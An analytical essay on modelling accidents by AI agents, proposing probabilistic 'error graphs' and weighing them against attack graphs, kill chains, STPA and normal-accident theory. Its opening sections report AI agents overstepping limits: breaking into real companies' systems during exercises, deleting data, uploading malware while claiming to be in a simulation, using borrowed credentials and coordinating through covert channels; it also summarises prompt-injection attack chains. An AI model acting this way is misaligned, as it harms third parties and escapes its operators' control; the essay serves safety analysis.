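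In a third case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a cybersecurity exercise that, according to its instructions, had no internet connection. Anthropic later discovered that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agent tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. Bouke quotes Anthropic's finding that the agent "attempted to give up seven more times". It then broke into a real third party's systems. A log of only the final outcome would make this agent look like one that never considered stopping, although the fault lay in the test software.

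Anthropic has disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during exercises of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

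This looks like an honest mistake about scope, but Anthropic now thinks that the models read the evidence in a way that suited their task and were reckless about possible harm. It first described all three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and changed its mind after a longer study. A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public site from which programmers install packages, and fifteen real systems installed it. In reruns, stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's statement that it made an honest mistake is therefore poor evidence that it did.

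### What 22 incidents have in common

To look for patterns, Bouke collected incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026. Each had to involve an agent that used tools and caused or attempted something outside its authorised scope. Each also needed a primary source from the developer, the evaluator or a public authority. The main results are these:

| Finding | Incidents (of 22) |
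|---|---|
| The agent had an effect outside its scope | 20 |
| Open network access helped to make the effect possible | 19 |
| The agent continued rather than stopped or asked for help | 13 |
| The task could not be completed within its scope | 6 |
| Several agents were involved | 7 |
| The incident happened in deployment, in ordinary use | 1 |

Of the remaining 21 incidents, 12 happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or related environments. In all seven incidents with several agents, the agents improvised a shared channel nobody had meant to give them, as they did at OpenAI.

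Thirteen agents continued, but the other nine did not necessarily stop. Five of those nine reports contain no mention of stopping. In one incident, Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions when it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model also stopped, but only after it had compromised someone else's system. In another case, the agent tried to abort and failed. In the last case, a test, Claude contacted regulators and journalists on its own initiative. Bouke counts this as overstepping because nobody had authorised it.

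These figures describe the published reports and can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. An investigator starts from the damage and traces it back, so the report records the attempt that succeeded. If an agent makes 50 out-of-scope attempts and only the last one succeeds, the report may leave out the first 49. If every attempt fails, there is usually no report. The 20 incidents with a real effect therefore don't show what share of out-of-scope attempts succeed.

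The collection also favours incidents from AI developers' tests, because developers keep transcripts and can search them afterwards, while a small company whose agent deletes a folder has little reason to publish anything. Bouke's table omits PocketOS, although it falls within the period. The rule about sources probably excluded it, since the public accounts came from the company that used the agent and the company that hosted the data, and neither had developed or evaluated the agent. The same bias partly explains why open network access is so prominent. An agent in a sandbox can harm outsiders only if the sandbox has a way out, whereas the two database deletions needed only permission to delete.

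The 22 incidents are not independent. Bouke names one evaluation company, Irregular, in connection with incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic attributes all four of its incidents to exercises from one partner, which brings Irregular's total to six. The May writes to OpenAI's package store are counted as a separate incident, although they are also an early part of the Hugging Face chain. A fault tree would treat a shared test environment as a possible common cause, and counting each incident separately gives that cause too much weight.

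The count of six impossible tasks is probably too low, because nine reports do not make clear whether the agent could have finished within its scope. When a second reader classified the same reports without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed on this question only 55% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a report contained enough information to judge. They agreed more often on whether the agent had stopped (77%) and whether several agents were involved (86%).

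Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which incident reports rarely include. Anthropic's first search does provide one. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs with unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. This rate is uncertain because four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and the search missed a batch of transcripts, including the January run with the failed abort.

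## Turning an attack graph into a graph of errors

An error graph shows how an agent doing legitimate work could cause harm by mistake. Like an attack graph, it consists of states joined by actions, but it needs more in each state and a probability on every move. Formally, it is a tuple G = (S, P, I, D, E), where

- S is a set of states, each of which describes both the computer system and what the agent has in its context;
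- P(s, s′) is the probability that a run now in state s moves next to state s′;
- I ⊆ S is the set of starting states, in which the agent has a legitimate task and nobody is attacking it;
- D ⊆ S is the set of harmful end states;
- E ⊆ S is the set of all other end states, in which the agent has finished without doing harm, the run has stopped, or someone has repaired the damage.

From any state that isn't an end state, the probabilities of all the possible next moves add up to 1.

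Other researchers already model agents in a similar way. *ProbGuard* (2025) treats an agent and its environment as one system that moves between states with certain probabilities. *SafetyDrift* (2026) starts, as an error graph does, with a routine request, here to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It models the run as an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one, and "absorbing" means that the chain has end states which a run never leaves. Each state combines how much sensitive data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become, and whether its actions can be reversed.

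### What the agent believes and remembers

The Markov assumption requires that any two runs in the same state have the same chances of each outcome, so the state has to include everything that affects the next move. For an intruder, a list of machines, access levels and changes to the network may be enough, but an AI agent's next move also depends on what it believes about the system and which instructions it still has.

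By its own account, the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting a test volume. An agent that knew the volume held live data would probably have acted differently, even with the same servers and token. An error graph therefore needs separate nodes for the two beliefs.

Memory matters for the same reason, and there is experimental evidence for this. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until the user approved. The harness then replaced the full context with a summary (compaction), and the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions. Based on the paper's figures, the agent deleted emails in 28 of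 the 75 sessions where the condition was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%).

This comparison alone can't prove that the missing condition caused the deletions, because the summaries may have differed in other ways. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the cause directly with the model GLM-5.1. The agent broke the operator's rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, but did not increase them when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserves. These effect sizes depend on the set-up, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones preserved the rule more often.

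Summaries of an agent's context tend to drop its constraints more often than its goal. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had stronger models rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were gone. The agents still knew what they were building because they could reread their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that keeps its goal but loses its limits is about the worst case for an error graph to omit.

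An analyst can add compaction to the graph as a separate move that changes only the agent's context. Beliefs are harder to include because nobody can observe them directly. The analyst can instead record what text is in the agent's context, such as whether the rule is still there and whether the agent has read anything that identifies the volume as live. The analyst has to be selective about which facts to record, because ten yes-or-no facts multiply the number of possible states by 1,024.

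### Mistaken actions as edges

The probabilities in an attack graph apply if the attacker tries the action, and the analyst assumes that attackers look for good routes. Phillips and Swiler wrote that they did "not expect to model human behavior at this point."

The probability of a mistaken move is the probability that the agent tries the action multiplied by the probability that the action works. For errors, the first factor matters more. An agent with a valid administrator's key can delete a disk almost every time it tries, so the risk depends mainly on how often it tries. An error graph therefore replaces the attacker's profile with a profile of the agent, which covers the model it runs on, its instructions, how its harness handles long runs and what it tends to do when something fails.

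The two factors can change separately. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested agents on maintenance tasks in which every out-of-scope action came from a benign request. When the researchers added a statement of what the task did and didn't authorise, no agent proposed a command labelled out of scope. Presumably the commands would have worked as well as before, but the agents no longer tried them. The researchers derived these statements from the reference answers, which made them unusually good, while users write vaguer ones or none at all.

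The absence of an attacker also changes how to combine several routes to the same harm. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that fault trees and attack trees (an older relative of attack graphs) treat an OR gate differently. In an attack tree, the gate takes the highest value among its branches, because the attacker picks the best one. In a fault tree, its value is the probability that at least one branch occurs. If there are ten independent ways to lose a database, each with a probability of 1%, the attack tree gives 1% and the fault tree gives nearly 10%. Closing any one route prevents only about a tenth of the accidents, so unlikely routes that a security analyst might ignore deserve more attention in an error graph.

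Edges also have preconditions, and the most important is usually a permission. Because permissions change during a run, the graph should attach them to states and not just to the agent as a whole. *CreepScope* (2026) measures which permissions an agent can still use at each point in a workflow, and reports that an operator can grant exactly what a task needs and still leave the agent exposed. For example, a key that the agent needs at step 3 may still work at step 200, when it can only make a mistake worse.

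### Harm without a goal

Attack graphs end in states that an attacker wants, but nobody wants the end states in D, so the analyst has to find them by listing what the organisation and others could lose. This list will be longer than a list of attackers' goals because it includes harms that few attackers would bother to cause. For example, an agent might cancel a stranger's job on a computing cluster because two names look alike.

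The agent does have a goal, which is to finish the task, but it can finish the task and still cause harm. If it merges two files correctly but empties one of them in the process, the run belongs in D even if the user is satisfied. The graph also has to include runs that end well. Sheyner and colleagues' model checker discards every state that can't lead to an attack, which makes sense when looking for weaknesses. An error graph without the runs that end well would still show how an accident could happen, but not whether it happens once in ten runs or once in a million.

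Recovery is a further complication because compact attack graphs, with one node per fact, assume that an attacker never loses a gain. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calls this the "monotonicity principle". The assumption removes duplicate paths and can remove loops, which keeps the graph small even for a large network. Some loops can remain, though, even for attacks. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) describes a network in which deleting a connection to break a loop would also delete the route by which some attackers first reach a machine.

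Agents break the assumption more thoroughly, because they undo changes, people restore data, and summaries remove instructions that users may later repeat. When Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the condition after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. An agent that forgets a prohibition is also more likely to use an option it already had, whereas an intruder who forgets a password has fewer options.

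An analyst can safely treat some actions as permanent, such as sending an email to an outsider. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent that was meant to clean up logs to free disk space but deleted the machine's entire log directory, which made the machine unstable. Whether that deletion is permanent depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere. "The agent has deleted the logs" should therefore be a state on the way to harm, with one branch to recovery and another to permanent loss. The state may also depend on time, as with a deletion that Railway's customers could undo for 48 hours but not afterward.

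### The kill chain without an intruder

Hutchins and colleagues' seven stages describe an attacker who starts outside a network and has to get in. An agent is already inside, with tools and credentials from its operator, so much of the chain doesn't apply to it.

| Kill-chain stage | Counterpart when an agent makes a mistake |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Partial. The agent reads files and settings to do its job, and may come across a key. |
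| Weaponization | None. |
| Delivery | None. The operator has already put the agent inside the system. |
| Exploitation | A workaround, often with someone else's authority instead of a software flaw. |
| Installation | Usually none. |
| Command and control | Usually none. The harness already directs the agent. |
| Actions on objectives | An irreversible act, but without the objective. |

OpenAI's agents are an exception to both entries marked "usually none", because they created administrator accounts and coordinated through a message board. Many of these agents knew they were overstepping.

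What remains can be arranged into a shorter sequence. The agent meets an obstacle, such as an error message or a missing file, and tries a workaround. The workaround uses borrowed authority, meaning a credential or permission that somebody granted for another purpose. The agent then does something it can't reverse. The obstacle has no equivalent in the kill chain, because an intruder doesn't need a failed task as a reason to break in.

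The PocketOS deletion follows this sequence exactly, but other errors don't. The agent that tried to cancel the wrong job had met no obstacle, and the agent that attached students' payment records to an email had neither met an obstacle nor borrowed anyone's authority. The sequence is best understood as one typical path through an error graph. A safeguard against borrowed credentials would block that path but wouldn't protect the students' records.

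*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) proposes a kill chain designed for agents, with four phases that follow an agent's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. An attacker plants misleading text in the agent's context ("semantic infection"), which corrupts the agent's reasoning ("cognitive compromise"). The attack then spreads to other agents through the agent's trusted identity ("agency propagation") and finally has irreversible effects ("systemic execution").

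All four phases have a counterpart without an attacker. An outdated document or a lost instruction can mislead an agent, which then makes a bad plan, passes its mistake to an agent that trusts it, and causes damage that nobody can undo. These phases apply to errors better than the original seven because they describe where an agent's work can go wrong, rather than how someone gets into a network. The defences are harder to reuse. Piccardo and colleagues define the first phase by the attacker's aim of getting a harmful message into the context, and a filter for such messages won't detect a missing rule.

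### Building the graph

Drawing an error graph by hand is feasible for one incident but not for a company's whole set of agents. An analyst can get the information for a larger graph from tool specifications and permissions, from source code, and from logs. Recent work covers each of these sources, though it focuses on attacks.

**Specifications and permissions.** Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL, a widely used program that generates attack graphs by logical deduction. MulVAL takes a list of facts about a system and a list of rules. A rule has the form

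L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that if L₁ to Lₙ all hold, then L₀ holds too. The program applies the rules to the facts, and the deductions become the graph.

ATAG adds facts about which agent receives the user's request, what tools each agent can run, which agents pass data to each other, which language model each one uses, what known weaknesses that model has and which safeguards are missing. One of its two case studies is a travel planner in which one agent picks a city, a second researches it on the web and a third writes the itinerary. ATAG's rules imply that an attacker can inject instructions into the first agent, because its model has a known weakness and nothing cleans its input. They also imply that this injection, combined with the second agent's internet access, allows the second agent to go beyond its intended role, which in turn allows the third to give the traveller false information.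 In the attack that Gandhi and colleagues describe, the itinerary sends the traveller to a dangerous place.

ATAG also scores each path. A rule's score includes the product of its preconditions' scores, and where several rules lead to the same result, ATAG uses the highest score. That is the attack-tree convention, and an error graph would have to replace it. The multiplication is also doubtful, since all three agents run on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and whatever fools one may well fool the next. The case studies are a weak test of whether ATAG can discover anything, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for particular attacks and then found those attacks in the graphs.

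Both of ATAG's sets of rules start with prompt injection. For errors, they would have to start with ordinary trouble. A rule might look like this (the example is illustrative and not from ATAG):

```
usesUnintendedKey(Agent) :-
    taskBlocked(Agent),
    canRead(Agent, File),
    containsKey(File, Key),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, 'keyIsolation').
```

The fact about the missing safeguard comes from ATAG, with only its value changed. But the rule establishes only that the agent could use the key, without giving a probability. And because the program never withdraws a conclusion, it can't represent an agent that later hands the key back or a person who restores the data.

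*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from an agent's source code and configuration files. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model, and an edge shows that one component calls another or sends it data. AgentLens then marks known or suspected weaknesses on the nodes and records the safeguards as constraints. It looks for paths from a point where outside input enters to an operation that could do damage, and tests each path by attacking the running agent in a realistic conversation.

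AgentLens found about 70 candidate paths in five popular open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. As the difference suggests, a path in a graph may not exist in practice, because a safeguard stops it or the model never takes the necessary step. One could study errors by keeping the graph and replacing the attacks with ordinary tasks. This would take far more runs, because the test would have to estimate how often each error occurs, whereas one successful attack is enough to confirm a vulnerability.

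Code also leaves things out. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analysed 67 collections of agent code and found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, such as running a command or writing to a file, with signs of a possible safeguard for only 13% of them. Cui labels connections with "may", as in "may guard", because code alone can't show that a safeguard works or that an agent will ever reach the operation. The analysis also doesn't infer what permissions the agent will have when it runs. Those permissions were decisive at PocketOS, where what the token could do depended on the company's account at Railway and couldn't be learned from the agent's code.

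*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the nodes that an error graph needs. Its graph, Agent-BOM (for "bill of materials", a list of parts), has two layers. One holds lasting things such as the model, its tools and its long-term memory. The other records a particular run: the goal as the agent understood it, its context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and what it observed afterwards. A plug-in for the agent platform OpenClaw builds the graph from live runs. An investigator can trace a suspicious action back to its source and forward to its effects, and check whether the path meets the conditions for a known type of attack.

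Li and colleagues explicitly exclude benign hallucinations, and their conditions reflect this. For example, a path counts as a hijacked goal only if it leads back to an untrusted input, a poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message. In an error chain, it may instead lead back to the user's own vague request or to an instruction that is no longer there. Agent-BOM would need conditions for these cases and a way to mark a belief as false.

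Each of these graphs describes particular runs, so an analyst would also have to combine many of them, merge similar states, and count how often runs move from each state to each of the others. These counts are the most direct source for the probabilities in P, but they are least reliable for rare moves. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 visits to a state, a log of 100 visits has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. It therefore makes sense to identify the possible moves from permissions and code, and to use logs to estimate how likely they are.

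### A worked example

The following illustrative graph loosely resembles the PocketOS incident, but its probabilities are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real agent.

| State | Move towards harm | Probability | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: the agent begins a routine task | A credential error blocks the task (S1) | 0.10 | The agent completes the task |
| S1: the task is blocked | The agent uses a credential not meant for the task (S2) | 0.10 | The agent stops, or completes the task in a permitted way |
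| S2: the agent has used the credential | The agent deletes a live volume (S3) | 0.10 | The agent completes the task or stops, without deleting the volume |
| S3: the volume is gone | The data is lost for good (H) | 0.5 | Someone recovers the data |

Each probability applies only to runs that have already reached the state in the first column. For instance, the 0.10 in the second row means that one in ten blocked agents uses the wrong credential. H is the only state in D. The PocketOS agent reached S3, and the run then ended in recovery because Railway had another copy.

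The first of the four numbers depends largely on the environment. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy and found that 675 of 2,051 trials, about a third, met at least one block. Most of the blocks were refused network connections, not credential errors. They were also spread very unevenly, since 14 of the 88 tasks with complete records had none and five accounted for half of the total. A single figure for "routine tasks" would hide this variation. The last number depends on who keeps backups and how quickly anyone finds them, and has little to do with the agent.

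The second and third depend on the agent's behaviour and are the hardest to obtain. *ScopeBench* (2026) offers a possible test for the second. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent can get the result it is after only by crossing a stated boundary, and five of the tasks involve reusing credentials the agent finds. But these are security exercises, and an agent looking for weaknesses may treat those credentials differently from how an agent tidying up a server would.

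The example also leaves out memory. Suppose that half of the agents in S1 have lost an instruction not to use other credentials. These agents move to S2 with probability 0.20, and the rest never do. The average is still 0.10, but repeating the instruction would remove the risk only for the agents that had lost it. To study that remedy, an analyst would have to split S1 in two.

For simplicity, the graph has no loops either, so a blocked agent gets only one chance to go wrong. Like every graph of this kind, it assumes that harm results from a chain of events, which some safety researchers consider the wrong way to think about accidents.

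## The objection that accidents are not chains

Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), argued that chains of events are a poor basis for preventing accidents in systems that depend on software. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, was writing about aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. But an error graph is a collection of such chains, so the argument applies to it too. It has four premises:

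1. Anyone who describes an accident as a chain has to select a few events and conditions from many, usually already knowing how it ended.
2. The chain has no natural beginning, so the choice of first event is arbitrary.
3. In many accidents, every component works as its designers intended.
4. Such accidents happen because nobody had adequate control over how the components affected each other.

Leveson concludes that engineers should study why a system's controls were too weak, instead of looking for a link in the chain to break.

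### Choosing the events

In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot, trying to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the plane towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the next. Among them are that the pilot did not check the new course, that the printed chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo, and that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate codes. Each explanation is logically sufficient, and each suggests a different remedy.

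The event chosen as the start of a chain also affects who looks responsible. In 1994 American fighters shot down a US Army helicopter over Iraq. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) recounts that the official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency, which made them look partly responsible. The chain left out that their commander had earlier exempted helicopters from the requirement to change frequency.

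Accounts of the PocketOS deletion raise the same problem. A chain that begins with the agent's login trouble makes the agent's decision look like the cause. The chain could also begin when somebody left a powerful token in an unrelated file, or when Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website but not those made through its API. People could have fixed both problems without changing the model.

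Hindsight is less of a problem for a graph that an analyst builds from permissions and code before anything has gone wrong. But the analyst also has to choose where that graph starts. The worked example in the previous section starts with a routine task and assumes the stray credential is already there. This is reasonable for calculating the risk per task, but it hides the easiest remedy, which is to remove the credential.

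### Accidents in which nothing fails

A computer at an English chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave everything as it was if any fault occurred. The computer had just added catalyst and was only starting to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. The software and equipment had all met their specifications, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

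This example shows that a chain of *failures* can't describe every accident, but it isn't a counterexample to chains of *events*, because the account above is one. Error graphs can already include steps that are correct on their own but harmful together, as when an agent attached students' payment records to a reminder. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson accepts that a good model should include chains of failures and go beyond them.

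The premise about control is harder to fit into a graph. In 1984 water got into a chemical tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the escaping gas killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had been washing pipes. But managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money, and had raised the threshold of its temperature alarm from 11 to 20 °C to match. The scrubber and the flare tower, which should have neutralised or burned off the gas, were also out of service. Leveson argues that if the worker had not triggered the accident, something else would have. A calculation that treated the safeguards as independent would have made their failing together look nearly impossible, although years of cost-cutting had contributed to all of the failures.

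### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier conclusion from the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that a system is prone to "normal accidents" if it has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads fast, with little slack to stop it. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a university as an example of a complex but loosely coupled system, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures there, but not all four interacting.

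OpenAI's package store, which agents turned into a message board, fits the first property well. Its coupling was looser, since staff had about two months to intervene. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, and a delay on deletions would have provided time to intervene.

Perrow thought that such accidents were rare but inevitable in these systems, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling, or limit the damage without foreseeing its cause. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever sinks the ship. Railway's disaster backups worked the same way, because they would have saved the data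 from almost any mistaken deletion.

Perrow's theory also partly supports thinking in terms of chains and combinations. *Accidents, Normal* attributes Bhopal to avoidable mistakes, and most accidents to ordinary component failures. It cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's potential but lacked the other conditions that made Bhopal a catastrophe. Minimal cut sets can record such combinations of a release and the conditions that make it catastrophic.

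### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on a "process model", its belief about the state of the process, so a command that seems sensible can be dangerous if that belief is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down, treats it as correct and disables the thrusters in mid-air.

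System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding hazards with this model. For example, suppose a company has one coding agent that maintains its servers and one supervisor who assigns tasks, approves risky commands and can stop a run.

The analyst starts with the losses that the company wants to prevent, such as the permanent loss of customer records, and then identifies the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard here is that the agent can delete the only copy of the live records, and this hazard exists even before the agent makes a mistake.

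Next the analyst draws the control structure. The supervisor controls the agent through tasks, approvals and the stop button, and gets feedback from the agent's messages and logs. The agent controls the servers through commands and gets feedback from their output. The agent is therefore both a controller and something a person has to control.

The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways in STPA, and the table shows them for one action by each controller.

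| How the action is unsafe | The agent deletes files | The supervisor stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | Old files fill the disk, and the database can't save new records | The supervisor lets the run continue after the agent has used a stray key |
| It causes a hazard | The agent deletes a live volume | The supervisor interrupts a database transfer and leaves both copies incomplete |
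| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old volume before it has finished copying the data | The supervisor stops the run after the deletion |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A clean-up continues into current files | The supervisor pauses the run but lets it resume before anyone has found the cause |

Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, the reasons why each unsafe action might occur. The agent might delete a live volume because it mistakes it for a test copy, and this might happen because the server lists volumes by number without naming their environment. If the approval request shows only the same number, the supervisor will have no better information than the agent, so the two safeguards will share a cause of failure. One resulting constraint would require every deletion request to name the environment, using information from the server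 and not from the agent.

An error graph could include the agent's false belief as a node. But it would normally show the supervisor as a checkpoint with some chance of catching the error, without representing what the supervisor can see. STPA can also cover the tools that people use to check a system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a safety-analysis tool built on a language model, treating the model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it identified include unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors.

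STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### Evidence from AI and industry

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used these ideas to classify the ways people might lose control of a system that contains an AI. They studied a simple arrangement in which people supervise the system while it runs. For each part of the control loop, they tabulated how the properties of an AI could make that part fail. Many of the causes lie with the supervisors, who may act too slowly or overestimate what the AI can do. They may also see a problem but keep the system running because their business depends on it, or relax a safeguard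 because no accident has happened yet, even though that could be luck.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. The loss was a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard was a threat that nobody had identified. In one scenario, the people who check samples of the agent's work miscalculate its error rate and then adjust the agent wrongly. In another, they add a keyword, which unexpectedly makes the agent less accurate overall. Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use and many of its rows relevant.

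The exercise shows that the approach can produce plausible scenarios, but not that other methods would miss them. The case was hypothetical, the same people wrote and tested the table, and they didn't compare the approach with another method. They also left out interactions among several agents, which were central to the Hugging Face incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. But attack graphs and fault trees are also structured, so this finding doesn't show whether STPA is better than they are.

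The best comparison that Leveson cites comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its carbon dioxide removal system using HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire identified its causes with less than half the people and time. This is encouraging, but it is only one system, and HAZOP is not a graph of event chains. Leveson, who developed STAMP, also acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons.

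### Hazards that nobody listed

Jackson and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance how an open-ended AI system will fail, and this objection applies to STPA as well as to graphs. In a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, they find that current methods can't handle the number of variables or their interactions. The European Union, in its code of practice, asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts don't agree on what that would be. The report concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but an open-ended agent making ordinary mistakes poses the same problem.

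Even with conventional machinery, a careful risk calculation can mislead if its list of possible failures is incomplete. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with a main relief valve and a backup. The operator ordered the main valve to open, saw the indicator lights come on, and left the backup alone. But the lights showed only that the valve had power. It was still closed, and the system exploded. A detailed risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had left out the wiring of the lights. An agent could make the same mistake if a backup tool returned "success" when it accepted a request, before carrying it out.

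Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the list more systematic in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). According to Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, assessors using the framework go through aspects of the AI system in four categories rather than starting from a few familiar scenarios. The categories are the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its environment lets it do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors ask how it could act as a bottleneck, how it interacts with others, and what hazards could come from the system being good or bad at something. The last question matters for benign errors because a list of dangerous capabilities would miss harm from incompetence.

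The assessors then trace pathways forward from the system's properties to harm in society, and backward from the harm to the properties that would make it possible. They place each risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, and they record their assumptions and uncertainty. This method should make it harder to overlook a whole category of hazard. But a category is much less specific than a sequence of actions, so an assessor could consider "access to a package store" and still not imagine that agents would use folder names to ask each other for help.

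STPA has the same limit. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a newer procedure for writing scenarios. One of its goals is to provide a way to review completeness and find gaps.

### What each approach finds

A graph can address part of Leveson's criticism by including the state of the controls. "The supervisor is approving requests without reading them" can be a node, and so can "the company is rushing a release". Suppose that a supervisor's review and a backup each fail on 10% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of days. If both fail on exactly the days when the company is rushing, they fail together on 10% of days. A graph with a node for rushing can represent this shared cause. But management factors may be hard to add to event models. According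 to *Engineering a Safer World*, one engineer tried to put them into fault trees in the 1970s and ended up with a general checklist of hundreds of questions.

The completeness objection is also weaker against some uses of a graph than others. If a graph shows that an agent can read a stray key and use it to delete live data, the company can confirm this and remove the key, even if the analyst has missed many other paths. The objection is much more serious when someone adds up the paths and presents the total as the risk. That total is at best a lower bound, and a graph may show no harmful paths only because the analyst missed them.

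STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson regards this as an advantage, defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, and argues that engineers who knew enough to measure a design flaw would do better to fix it. This argument is convincing for a missing delay on deletions, which is easy to add. It helps less when a supervisor has time to review only 20 commands a day and the analysis has produced 320 scenarios.

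The Hugging Face incident shows what each method is likely to miss. A graph of the agents' states could trace how a shared credential led to the package store, then to the internet and then to another company's servers. It could also show which steps had alternatives, so that closing one route would not have been enough. STPA has no comparable way to count routes or estimate how often agents would take them, but it would direct attention to the responders who let the cybersecurity test continue after the alarm in June. Their decision, a missing control action based on an incomplete process model, might not appear in a graph of the agents' actions.

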